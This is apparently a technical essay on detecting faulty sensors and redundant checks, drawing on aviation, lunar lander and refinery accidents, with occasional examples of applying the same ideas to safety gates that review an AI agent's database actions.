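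The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, as pilots are trained to do. But the automatic trim had moved the stabilizer to its nose-up limit as the aircraft slowed. The flight controls then switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim, and a message to trim by hand appeared, but none of the pilots reacted to it. The thrust and the stabilizer together forced the nose up to 57 degrees, and the speed fell below 40 knots. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first stall warning. The investigators attributed the crash to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration of protections that the blocked sensors had made unavailable. Any of several ordinary precautions, such as covering the sensors or testing at the proper altitude, would probably have saved the seven people on board.

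One automatic comparison did reveal the fault, which had been masked by two sensors agreeing. The aircraft calculates its weight in two ways. One method puts the speed and angle of attack into the lift equation above, and the other subtracts the fuel burned from the take-off weight. With α frozen, a 20% drop in speed reduces the first result to 64% of its proper value and leaves the second unchanged. The difference between them is a residual, as described in the opening section. The aircraft only displayed the message CHECK GW (for "gross weight") on a cockpit data screen, and the crew did not notice it. A gate that finds a discrepancy like this should hold the action, because a message only helps if someone notices it and works out what it means.

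### A healthy sensor voted out

In a near-accident six years later, the computers permanently rejected the one sensor that had not frozen. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The angle at which the stall protection intervenes falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Near 31,000 feet it dropped just below the frozen readings, and the computers pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled back on the sidestick without effect. About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3 because it disagreed with the other two. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the captain could level it, and he then had to keep the stick pulled back.

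Near Pamplona, frozen sensors activated the stall protection on an aircraft that was flying normally, whereas at Perpignan they had removed it from one that was about to stall. Maintenance staff on the ground looked at the raw angles the aircraft had transmitted, suspected that two sensors had frozen, and suggested switching off the units that used them. The crew switched off one unit. With sensor 3's unit already rejected, this put the flight controls into a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft handled normally again.

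The vote did not use evidence available to the ground staff that sensor 1 was stuck. A vane in moving air keeps twitching, but the flight recorder showed sensor 1 at exactly 4.2 degrees for minutes. Checking each sensor's own history can therefore expose a stuck vane even when another sensor agrees with it.

Shared faults of this kind were not new. Seventeen years before Perpignan, DGAC's *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), a French airworthiness directive, addressed the A320. After the Lufthansa incident, EASA made a crew procedure compulsory in December 2014. Its *AD 2015-0135R3* (2018), a directive first issued in 2015, deals with replacing the sensors. The figure of one in a billion for two simultaneous failures on the A330 rested on the manufacturers' analyses of their own data units, which do not cover external causes such as a water hose or the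 weather.

It is easy to build an equivalent flaw into an AI agent's checks by accident. Suppose a gate checks three inventories to find out what db-7f3 is, and two of them are copied from last week's export. If the database has changed role since then, the two old copies outvote the live record. If the gate also rejects outliers permanently, it discards its only correct source, and the two old copies agree on the wrong answer in every later vote.

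### When one faulty source sends out different values

During the Qantas flight, the two channels inside each computer sampled the data units at slightly different moments, so they calculated different angles when the data contained short spikes. This differs slightly from the description so far, in which a faulty sensor gives every computer the same false number. The mismatch between channels caused computer 1 to lose elevator control and then computer 3 to shut down, although the original fault was in a data unit.

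In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied the worst version of this problem, in which a faulty participant can behave in any way, including sending different values to different recipients. They required all healthy participants to settle on the same value, which must be the one the sender sent if the sender is healthy. They proved that tolerating m faulty participants takes at least 3m + 1 participants in total, so four for one fault and seven for two.

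Three units are too few to tolerate even one faulty unit. Suppose C sends a reading to A and B, which then tell each other what they received. A received 5, but B reports 50. Either C sent different values or B is misreporting what it received, and A cannot tell which. Because B might be faulty, A has to keep the 5 it received directly from C. For the same reason, B has to keep 50. If C was the faulty unit, A and B are both healthy but have settled on different values.

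Adding a fourth participant, D, solves this. A, B and D each pass on what they received from C, and each takes the median of the three values. If C is faulty and sent 5, 50 and 20, all three have the same list and choose 20. If C is healthy and sent 5 to everyone, one false report from B cannot shift the median from 5. The 3m + 1 limit assumes that participants can misreport what they heard. It would no longer apply if messages carried signatures that nobody could forge, because A could then see exactly what C had sent to B.

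The ordinary median needs only 2m + 1 sources to tolerate m bad ones, but it assumes that every component computing it receives the same readings. In a distributed database, two copies may briefly hold different values even when nothing malicious has happened. If a gate reads one copy and the agent's tool reads another, both can work correctly and still act on different values. Passing one recorded reading to every component prevents this disagreement, but every component then depends on that reading being correct.

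### The A320 recall: a fault inside the computer

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down without a command and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. According to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover of the elevator aileron computers, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

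A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The software engineer Daniels traces the problem to a recent software release for these computers that was susceptible to single-event upsets, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit in a memory cell or processor. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify affected computers before the next flight. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that around 6,000 aircraft were affected and that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update.

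In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might have needed the work. It warns that an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. When the European regulator renewed its own order in July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue incident.

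The directives place the suspected malfunction in the flight control computer, not in a sensor. They do not specify whether the data went wrong before or after the computer compared its inputs. If it happened afterwards, three accurate sensors and a correct vote would not have helped, because the error entered between the checked value and the elevator. The A330's monitoring channels check for errors introduced there by comparing the elevator's actual position with a separate calculation, but they can respond only once the elevator has begun to move.

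A gate for an AI agent also has to cover the steps between its check and the action. It may correctly establish that db-7f3 is the test copy and approve the deletion, but a script may then fill in a variable and send the hosting provider a different identifier. To prevent this, the gate has to send the command itself or check, at the moment of sending, that the finished command matches the one it approved.

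## The HAKUTO-R moon lander: comparing a sensor with a prediction

Small vehicles often cannot carry three sensors for every quantity, so engineers compare a sensor's reading with a value that software calculates. The Tokyo company ispace did this on its first moon lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1. On 26 April 2023 the lander's altimeter gave a correct reading, but the software discarded the reading because it differed too much from the calculated altitude. The lander ran out of fuel about 5 km above the surface and crashed.

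### What happened at the crater rim

The lander had a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground, and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration. Software can add up accelerations to get speed, and speeds to get position, so it can estimate altitude without a view of the ground. SpaceNews reports that the measured and estimated altitudes had converged before the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where it was due to land.

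The ground dropped by about 3 km at the rim, and the measured altitude rose by the same amount. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the software filtered out any altitude reading too far from its own estimate. The gap exceeded the limit, so the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and blocked its readings from then on. At the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and sinking at less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and its estimated altitude was zero. It kept sinking slowly until the fuel ran out, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

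The drop at the rim explains only 3 of the 5 km. ispace's account does not explain the other 2 km, though an inertial estimate does drift when no altimeter corrects it.

ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the company had included the filter to protect the control system against a sensor hardware failure. This was a sensible precaution, because a lander that follows a broken rangefinder may brake too early or too late. But the designers underestimated how much the height of the ground would vary.

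ispace had originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the critical design review of February 2021, to get more out of the mission for itself and its payload customers. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, the company chose Atlas only a month before the December 2022 launch and had done its extensive testing for the plain. ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. More simulated descents over the plain would not have helped, because the measured altitude never jumps by 3 km there. The US company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

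### Parity relations: checking readings without knowing the truth

Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide fault detection into two stages. Software first calculates residuals, then decides whether they indicate a fault. The simplest way to calculate them is to combine the readings so that the unknown true value cancels out. Chow (1980), in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, developed this idea from earlier work by Potter and Suman. It starts from

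y = Hx + f

where y is the list of sensor readings, x the list of true quantities, H a matrix that gives what each sensor should read for any x, and f the list of sensor errors. A healthy sensor has an error of zero, if we ignore noise for now. The designer then looks for a matrix V with VH = 0. Multiplying both sides by V gives

Vy = VHx + Vf = Vf

The true values cancel, so Vy depends only on the errors. Each row of V defines a parity relation, a combination of readings that should equal zero.

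For three sensors of one quantity, H is a column of three ones. Any row of V that adds up to zero will do, such as (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). These rows give two residuals, y₁ − y₂ and y₂ − y₃. If one sensor reads 10 too high, they come out as follows:

| Faulty sensor | y₁ − y₂ | y₂ − y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Sensor 2 | −10 | 10 |
| Sensor 3 | 0 | −10 |

A larger error increases these numbers but doesn't change their pattern, so the pattern identifies the faulty sensor. The number of independent parity relations is the number of sensors minus the number of unknown quantities. The two vanes of the 737 MAX measure one quantity, so they have only one parity relation, which isn't enough to show which vane is wrong.

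Different sensors can check each other if their measurements overlap. *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971) considers three gyros that measure rotation about three perpendicular axes. A fourth gyro parallel to one of them can replace only that one, but if engineers tilt it so that it senses part of the rotation about every axis, it can replace any of the three. Four gyros measuring three unknown rotations give one parity relation, which reveals a fault but does not identify the faulty gyro. A fifth gyro at another angle adds a second relation, and each of the five possible faults then produces a different pattern across the two relations.

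### Observers: predictions that use earlier readings

HAKUTO-R's software compared a current reading with an estimate built from earlier measurements. Chow calls this temporal redundancy, and illustrates it with a vehicle that measures its speed u and its acceleration a. Over a time step of length T, the two should satisfy

u(k+1) = u(k) + T a(k)

Suppose the speed sensor suddenly starts to read 10 metres per second too high. Software can check each reading against the previous one with the residual u(k) − u(k−1) − T a(k−1). The residual is 10 for one step. It then returns to zero because both speed readings contain the same error, which cancels, so a detector that misses the first step gets no further evidence.

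Alternatively, the software can start from one trusted speed and update it using only the accelerometer, which is called open-loop prediction. The residual then stays at 10 for as long as the fault lasts, but small accelerometer errors accumulate and the prediction drifts.

An observer is a compromise. It corrects its predicted speed û with a fraction h of each residual r:

r(k) = u(k) − û(k)

û(k+1) = û(k) + T a(k) + h r(k)

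The corrections limit the drift, but they also pull the prediction towards the faulty reading. With h = 0.2, the residual falls from 10 to 8, then to 6.4, and is about 1 after ten steps. The sensor's error hasn't changed by then, but the observer's estimate is almost as wrong, so the detector has to react while the residual is still large.

Beard used observers to locate faults, choosing the corrections so that each fault pushes the residuals in a different direction. He proved that a suitable filter exists for any single failure in the part of the system that the sensors can observe. Once HAKUTO-R's software had blocked the rangefinder, its altitude estimate was in effect an open-loop prediction, with nothing to correct its errors.

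### The innovation test

A Kalman filter is an observer that works out the size of each correction from how uncertain the prediction and the sensor are. It expresses uncertainty as variance, the square of the typical error. Gustafsson, in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, shows that it is formally related to the parity method above. For a single altitude, a filter that also checks its readings works like this:

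1. Predict the altitude and the variance P of that prediction.
2. Take a reading z and subtract the prediction. The difference v is called the innovation.
3. Calculate how much v should vary when nothing is wrong: S = P + R, where R is the variance of the sensor's noise.
4. Compare v²/S with a limit.
5. If v²/S is below the limit, add Kv to the prediction, where K = P/S, and reduce P to (1 − K)P. If it is above the limit, keep the prediction unchanged.
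6. Increase P to allow for errors that build up before the next reading.

Dividing v² by S measures how surprising an error in metres is. If the model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, v²/S has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and for a healthy sensor it exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already included statistical tests on innovations. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) uses the same ratio to judge which of several models best fits the data.

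ispace's filter is not public, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the predicted altitude has a typical error of 100 m and the rangefinder one of 20 m. At the crater rim, v is 3,000 m and

S = 100² + 20² = 10,400

v²/S = 9,000,000 / 10,400 ≈ 865

This is far above 6.63, so the filter rejects the reading. In fact, it would reject any gap larger than about 263 m.

Now suppose the designer also allows for unknown terrain, with a typical height variation of 1,500 m. S grows to 2,260,400 and v²/S falls to about 4, so the filter accepts the same reading, even though the rangefinder and the ground are unchanged. The number of metres of disagreement that the 6.63 limit allows depends on S, which includes the designer's assumptions about what can happen during the descent.

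The looser test also lets more faults through. It accepts gaps of up to about 3,870 m, so a broken rangefinder that reads 3 km too high would pass. A terrain map is a better solution. With a map that gives the height of the ground below to within about 50 m, the software can predict the jump at the rim. It then needs to tolerate gaps of only about 290 m and can still catch a rangefinder that is 3 km off. But the map has to cover the actual route, so changing the landing site requires new map data and new tests.

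Where the designer enters the 1,500 m also affects the estimate, although the reading passes the test either way. If it goes into P, as uncertainty about the prediction, K is close to 1 and the filter applies almost the whole 3,000 m correction. If it goes into R, as sensor noise, K is about 0.004 and the estimate moves by only 13 m.

### Working out which source is wrong

With one altimeter and one inertial estimate, a gap of 3,000 m has at least three explanations: the rangefinder has failed, the inertial estimate is wrong, or the ground has dropped. HAKUTO-R's software allowed for only the first. Suppose a lander also has a radar altimeter. The three comparisons would then show these patterns:

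| Cause | Laser vs prediction | Radar vs prediction | Laser vs radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser fault | differ | agree | differ |
| Radar fault | agree | differ | differ |
| Wrong prediction or unexpected terrain | differ | differ | agree |

A second inertial unit would be much less useful here. Neither unit can sense the ground, so at the rim both would give the old altitude, and a majority vote would reject the rangefinder's reading two to one.

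Chow describes a general rule for reading such tables. The designer chooses parity relations so that each component appears in at least one of them and is absent from at least one other. When a single component fails, the relations that contain it break and the rest hold, so the faulty component is the one that all the broken relations share. The software must not decide too early. In one of Chow's examples, a sensor fault disturbs one relation a step later than another, and a detector that acts on the earlier disturbance alone would identify a healthy actuator as faulty.

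Real residuals are messier than the ones in the table because no model is exact. In *A Comprehensive Case Study of Data-Driven Methods for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault*, Cartocci, Napolitano and colleagues (2021) used flight data from a light aircraft to fit formulas that predict each of 14 sensors' readings from other measurements. They then calculated the pattern of residuals that an error in each sensor would cause. Their software attributes the fault to the sensor whose pattern is closest to the observed one, giving less weight to variations that also occur in fault-free flight. It can also combine evidence from successive readings, which reduces false alarms but slightly delays the diagnosis. The method assumes that the fault is in a sensor. Cartocci and colleagues point out that a fault elsewhere in the aircraft with the same pattern would look the same as a sensor fault. HAKUTO-R's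 software made a similar error when it mistook a change in the terrain for a rangefinder fault.

### Faults that leave no residual

Some errors cancel out of Vy along with the truth. If f has the form Hc for some list of numbers c, then

Vf = VHc = 0

Such an error lies in the range of H. With three altimeters, this means all three are wrong by the same amount. If each reads 500 m too high, the readings are identical to those of three working altimeters on a lander 500 m higher, so no threshold or algorithm can detect the fault from the readings alone.

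If only two of the three sensors share an error, the residuals are nonzero but misleading. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both read 10 too low. The two residuals are then 0 and −10, the same as if sensor 3 read 10 too high. This is why the two frozen sensors near Perpignan made the healthy one look faulty.

To guard against such common-mode failures, the designer needs a measurement that relates to x differently, which adds a new kind of row to H. For instance, process plants can compare a tank's level with the flow in and out.

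### Letting a rejected source back in

Any filter will sometimes reject a true reading. On HAKUTO-R the error became permanent because the software also blocked every later reading from the rangefinder, the instrument that could have corrected its altitude estimate. Mehta presumes that the rangefinder kept reporting the higher altitude.

One remedy is to let the filter's uncertainty grow while it is rejecting readings. In the illustration, the filter accepts a 3,000 m gap once the typical error of its prediction reaches about 1,165 m. If the lander's vertical speed is uncertain by 2 m/s, the altitude uncertainty grows by 2 m every second, and the filter accepts the rangefinder again after almost ten minutes. If the designer claims that the speed is accurate to 0.2 m/s, this takes more than an hour and a half, far longer than a lander can hover. Overconfidence about drift therefore makes the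 first rejection more likely and delays the recovery.

The designer can also write a rule for readmitting a rejected sensor. After the rim, the measured altitude should have decreased at about the rate the lander was sinking. A step-by-step residual like Chow's would show a single spike of 3,000 m followed by values near zero, which rules out a stuck or erratic rangefinder but not a constant error of 3,000 m. The rule therefore needs other evidence too, and the descent could have supplied some. The lander kept sinking after its estimated altitude reached zero, until its tanks were empty. Software can treat the absence of an expected touchdown as a reason to doubt its altitude estimate and test the rejected sensor again.

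Willsky found a similar problem in a method that runs several Kalman filters side by side, each based on a different hypothesis about the system. After each reading, the software multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted that reading, then rescales the results to add up to one. If rounding sets a probability to zero, multiplication can never raise it again. Willsky prevents this by setting a lower limit on each probability, typically between 0.001 and 0.00001. Suppose the hypothesis "the ground has dropped" starts at 0.001, and each new reading is ten times as probable under it as under the alternative. Its probability reaches about 50% after three readings and about 99% after five. Willsky also resets filters that have drifted far off, because otherwise the filter for a hypothesis that has just become true may take a long time to predict well.

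If a system readmits rejected sensors too easily, an erratic one can keep rejoining, so Airbus made rejection last for the whole flight on the A330. A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence to restore a source than to keep one, preferably evidence that does not come from the source itself.

ispace's second lander showed that better rules for accepting readings are not enough. It crashed in June 2025 after its rangefinder was late in producing valid measurements, which left it unable to slow down in time. ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* adds that this model was flying for the first time, because the supplier of the earlier one had stopped making it. Company officials said that the software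 fixes from the first mission had worked, as *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports. But no filter can accept a reading that does not arrive. A second altimeter based on a different principle might have helped in both crashes, by confirming the jump in 2023 and by supplying the missing distance in 2025.

Kelso, a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of a commercial lunar lander, argues in *Landing is only the beginning* (2026) that engineers should design landers for sensor failures as well as normal performance. After the second crash, ispace decided to choose its landing sensors again and expand its tests, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen. Its next lander, ULTRA, passed its preliminary design review in November 2026 and should launch in 2028, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

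An AI agent's gate can make the HAKUTO-R mistake with a database. Suppose db-7f3 has had about three connections for months, and the count jumps to 340 because the team has put it into production. A gate that treats the jump as a monitoring error and keeps the old figure will approve deleting the database, even though the jump was the only sign that it had changed. Unlike a lander in mid-descent, the gate can wait until someone explains the jump.

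### Calculated sensors on airliners

A vote among three sensors can fail when two share a fault, so engineers want airliners to use calculated values alongside measured ones. Lopes and colleagues at Airbus and the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS reviewed more than 40 papers on faults in the sensors that measure airspeed, angle of attack and related quantities. About 80% propose a virtual sensor, software that estimates one quantity from others. A virtual sensor can help identify the working sensor when the other two are faulty. It can also replace a measurement that the computers have rejected, so that the aircraft keeps its autopilot and automatic protections.

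The main obstacle is the accuracy of the model. Chow recommends relying on the relations that engineers know best. For example, the link between acceleration and velocity is exact, but the link between speed and aerodynamic force comes from experiments and can be quite inaccurate. The most common type of model in the review fits this advice because it describes an aircraft's motion without the forces that cause it. Including those forces makes it possible to tell more sensors apart, but it requires lift figures that change with the position of the control surfaces, and sometimes a model of engine thrust.

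Wind is a problem even when the law of motion is exact. Satellite navigation measures an aircraft's speed over the ground, while its Pitot tubes measure its speed through the air. With a tailwind of 30 metres per second, an aircraft moving at 240 over the ground has an airspeed of 210. A model that assumes still air predicts 240, so the residual is −30 even though every sensor is working. Some of the papers assume constant wind and others let it change slowly, but strong gusts and sudden changes remain difficult. As with the moon lander, a real change in the surroundings looks like a broken sensor.

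A threshold high enough to tolerate gusts hides more faults, but a lower one causes more false alarms, which distract the pilots and can trigger unnecessary corrections. Lopes and colleagues consider false alarms especially harmful during take-off, landing and turbulence, and ask researchers to report when they occur as well as how often. They favour methods that learn normal behaviour from flight data, partly because these can adapt to changing conditions. The evidence for these methods is still limited because most papers proposing them used simulated data. Cartocci and colleagues did use real flights, but had to add the faults artificially.

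The calculations must also run on flight computers with limited processing power, and the manufacturer has to convince regulators that the calculations are reliable. For duplicated hardware, engineers can calculate the system's reliability from the known failure rates of its components. Hu and Seiler point out that a system with calculated redundancy also depends on its fault-detection algorithm. The manufacturer must therefore establish both how often the sensors fail and how often the algorithm misses a fault or rejects a healthy sensor.

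## Texas City and Buncefield: mass balances and separate shutdown systems

The level in a tank is easier to predict than a lander's altitude, which requires a map of the ground, or an aircraft's airspeed, which requires an estimate of the wind. Liquid that has flowed into a tank and has not flowed out must still be inside, and engineers call a check based on this a mass balance. In 2005, a mass balance could have exposed false level readings at an oil refinery in Texas City and at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A vessel overflowed at each site and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people in Texas and injuring more than 40 in England. Each vessel also had a second, separate level sensor, but neither worked.

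### A tower that filled while its gauge fell

On 23 March 2005, BP restarted a distillation tower at Texas City after a month of maintenance. The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall and separated a flammable liquid called raffinate into a lighter and a heavier part. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) attributes the explosion that followed to organizational and safety failings at all levels of BP. One immediate problem was a muddled instruction about which storage tanks were full. The control room operator took it to mean that he should close the valve through which the heavier liquid left the tower. Pumps then fed raffinate into the tower for more than three hours while almost nothing came out.

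The level transmitter covered a range of only 5 feet, within the bottom 9 feet of the tower. It weighed a body hanging in the liquid, which seems lighter as the liquid rises around it. Once the liquid covers the body completely, a further rise makes no difference, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. Tests after the accident indicated that the submerged transmitter would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. At 300°F (149°C), the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, raffinate is only about 0.55 times as dense as water. The reading should then be

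0.55 / 0.705 ≈ 78%

and 78% is what the control room showed shortly before the overflow. Heating the liquid had made the reading fall while the level rose. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different fluid.

The operator believed the reading because, in his experience, the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up. Other devices should have shown him that the reading was wrong. An alarm driven by the transmitter had sounded at 3:09 a.m., while the night shift was filling the bottom of the tower, and stayed on all day, so it gave no new warning. A separate switch should have triggered an alarm at 7.9 feet, but its worn parts had jammed. The operator took the silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. A sight glass, through which workers could have seen the liquid, had been too dirty to use for years. The day before, a supervisor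 had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete.

At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. Its weight helped force open three relief valves, and about 51,900 gallons flowed towards a disposal drum with an open stack. The drum's high-level alarm also failed. Liquid shot out of the stack, and at 1:20 the vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near trailers beside the unit, and injured another 180 workers.

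### Checking the gauge against the flows

If h₀ is the starting level, A the tower's cross-section, and F_in and F_out the flows in and out, the level after a time t should be

h = h₀ + (F_in − F_out) t / A

The tower was 12.5 feet across inside, which gives a cross-section of about 123 square feet. The feed was 20,000 barrels a day, or about 4,680 cubic feet an hour. With nothing leaving, the level had to rise by

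4,680 / 123 ≈ 38 feet per hour

The night shift had left about 13 feet of liquid in the tower, and the feed restarted at 9:51 a.m. The table compares the calculated level with the gauge reading and the true level, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board worked out afterwards.

| Time | Gauge | Mass balance | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 89 ft | 98 ft |
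| 12:42 p.m. | 8 ft | 122 ft | 140 ft |

The investigators also used mass-balance calculations, so the exact match at 11:16 is weaker evidence than it looks. The later results are too low because the calculation above uses volumes and assumes constant density, but liquid expands when heated. The mass in the tower depends only on the flows, so expansion doesn't affect it. The residual was 58 feet by 11:16, two hours before the explosion. The Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* reports BP's own count of about 2,500 barrels added by 1 p.m., two-thirds of what the whole tower could hold. Over the same period, the gauge reading fell by almost a foot.

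An automatic check could have reacted much sooner. With a threshold of 5 feet, the gauge's entire range, and a rise of 38 feet an hour, the residual would have passed the threshold in eight minutes, more than three hours before the overflow. The outlet flow meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day through a closed valve. Even with that false outflow, the predicted rise is 30 feet an hour, so the alarm would have come only two minutes later.

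A better objection is that the feed might have been filling pipes and heat exchangers instead of the tower. The operator expected some of it to go there, because the night shift's logbook entry did not make clear that the other equipment was already full. A designer would have to raise the threshold to allow for this. But the pumps were delivering 35,000 gallons an hour, so the explanation would have become less plausible with each minute.

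Nobody at Texas City calculated the mass balance. The control system showed the flow into the unit and the flow out on separate screens, and the start-up procedure did not require a balance or explain how to calculate one. British regulators had recommended showing such balances to operators after a 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where a tower had also filled for hours with its outlet shut. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made the same recommendation to BP.

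The mass balance alone doesn't show which instrument is wrong, just as comparing the two vanes on the 737 MAX doesn't show which vane is wrong. A second comparison, between the outlet meter and the valve's position, would have shown that the meter was wrong, because the valve was closed and the flow should have been zero.

Large plants have hundreds of meters, and small errors keep their readings from ever balancing exactly. Data reconciliation adjusts all the readings at once, by as little as possible, until they balance. It makes larger adjustments to less accurate meters. Suppose a vessel's level is steady, its inlet meter reads 100 units, and its two outlet meters read 58 and 39, so 3 units are missing. If the typical errors of the three meters are 1, 1 and 2, their variances are 1, 1 and 4. Dividing the missing 3 units in those proportions changes the readings to 99.5, 58.5 and 41, which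 are believable corrections. At Texas City, the readings were out of balance by about 16,000 barrels a day on a feed of 20,000. No believable set of corrections could have closed that gap, which is a sign that at least one instrument had failed.

The same bookkeeping works for data. Suppose an AI agent has copied 10,000 customer records to a new database and is about to delete the old one. If the copying tool rejected 40 records, the new database should contain 9,960. If a gate counts only 6,200, it should pause the deletion, even if the tool reported success.

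### A command is not a position

In the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators mistook a command for its result. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened as it should when the pressure rose, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The operators relied on the light, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency cooling because another indicator led them to think the system was too full, and the reactor core was severely damaged. The US President's Commission on the accident found that the plant had installed the light in response to the valve sticking open a year earlier. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, counts the lack of an indicator showing the valve's actual position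 among the root causes.

Texas City had a milder version of the same problem. The operator began opening the outlet valve at 12:42 p.m. and increased the setting several times, but no liquid left the unit until 12:59. AI agents often face a similar delay, because many cloud services confirm that they have accepted a request before they carry it out. If an agent needs a server to be off before it detaches the server's disk, "stop request accepted" is not enough, because, like the light at Three Mile Island, it confirms the command and not the result. The gate should check whether the server is still running.

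### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Buncefield's Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major industrial hazards, says that the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning and the displayed level stopped rising. The control room had three high-level alarms for the tank, but all three relied on that gauge, so none sounded. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after 6 a.m. The fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

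Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the flow into the tank as 550 cubic metres an hour, so in the hour after the gauge stuck, the tank gained about 9% of its capacity while the displayed level stayed the same. A mass balance with a threshold of 1% of capacity would have raised an alarm within seven minutes.

Unlike their counterparts in Texas, the supervisors at Buncefield had no figure for the flow into Tank 912. They controlled one of the three pipelines that served the depot and had no display of the flow in the other two, one of which was filling the tank. In theory they could work out the flow from how fast the tank was filling, but they needed the gauge to do that. A mass balance can check a gauge only if the flow figure comes from another source, because a flow calculated from a stuck gauge would be zero and would match the false level reading.

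Staff who distrusted the gauges improvised their own balance. IChemE describes how they used a tank's spare space and the filling rate to calculate when it would be full, then set a timer. This was sensible but depended on a steady flow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. A tank with 1,240 cubic metres of spare space would fill in two and a quarter hours at the lower rate but in less than an hour and a half at the higher one, so a timer set for the lower rate could ring about 50 minutes too late.

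Software could have checked the level against the filling data. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar function already installed at Buncefield. An operator entered a tank's intended movement, and the system compared it with the direction the level actually moved. The function had apparently not been set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and operators had not been using it properly.

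The last defence was an independent high-level switch, mounted above the gauge's alarm levels. When the floating lid inside the tank lifted a weight, the switch was supposed to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. It had a test lever that stayed horizontal in normal use and was raised to imitate a full tank. The lever also had a lower position because customers could buy the switch to detect low levels, but on a high-level switch that position disabled it.

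A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer did not explain this to the firm that installed the switch. The firm's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test or drop into it. The last person to test the switch would have seen the alarm work, but may then have left the switch disabled. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is a better safeguard than a padlock because nobody has to remember to fit it.

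The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, about once a week, and nobody had established why. Suppose that once a year it stuck and nobody noticed before the tank was full. If the switch failed one time in a hundred, the tank would overflow about once a century, but if the switch was disabled, it would overflow every year. The tank nominally had two layers of protection in both cases. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action.

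### Safety instrumented systems

The Buncefield switch was a simple form of what engineers call a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in process plants, treats protection as a job separate from normal control. For a tank, the system would work like this:

1. A sensor that the normal controls do not use measures the level.
2. A separate logic unit compares the level with a fixed limit.
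3. If the level passes the limit, the logic unit closes a separate valve on the inlet.
4. The valve stays closed until a person has found the cause and resets the system.

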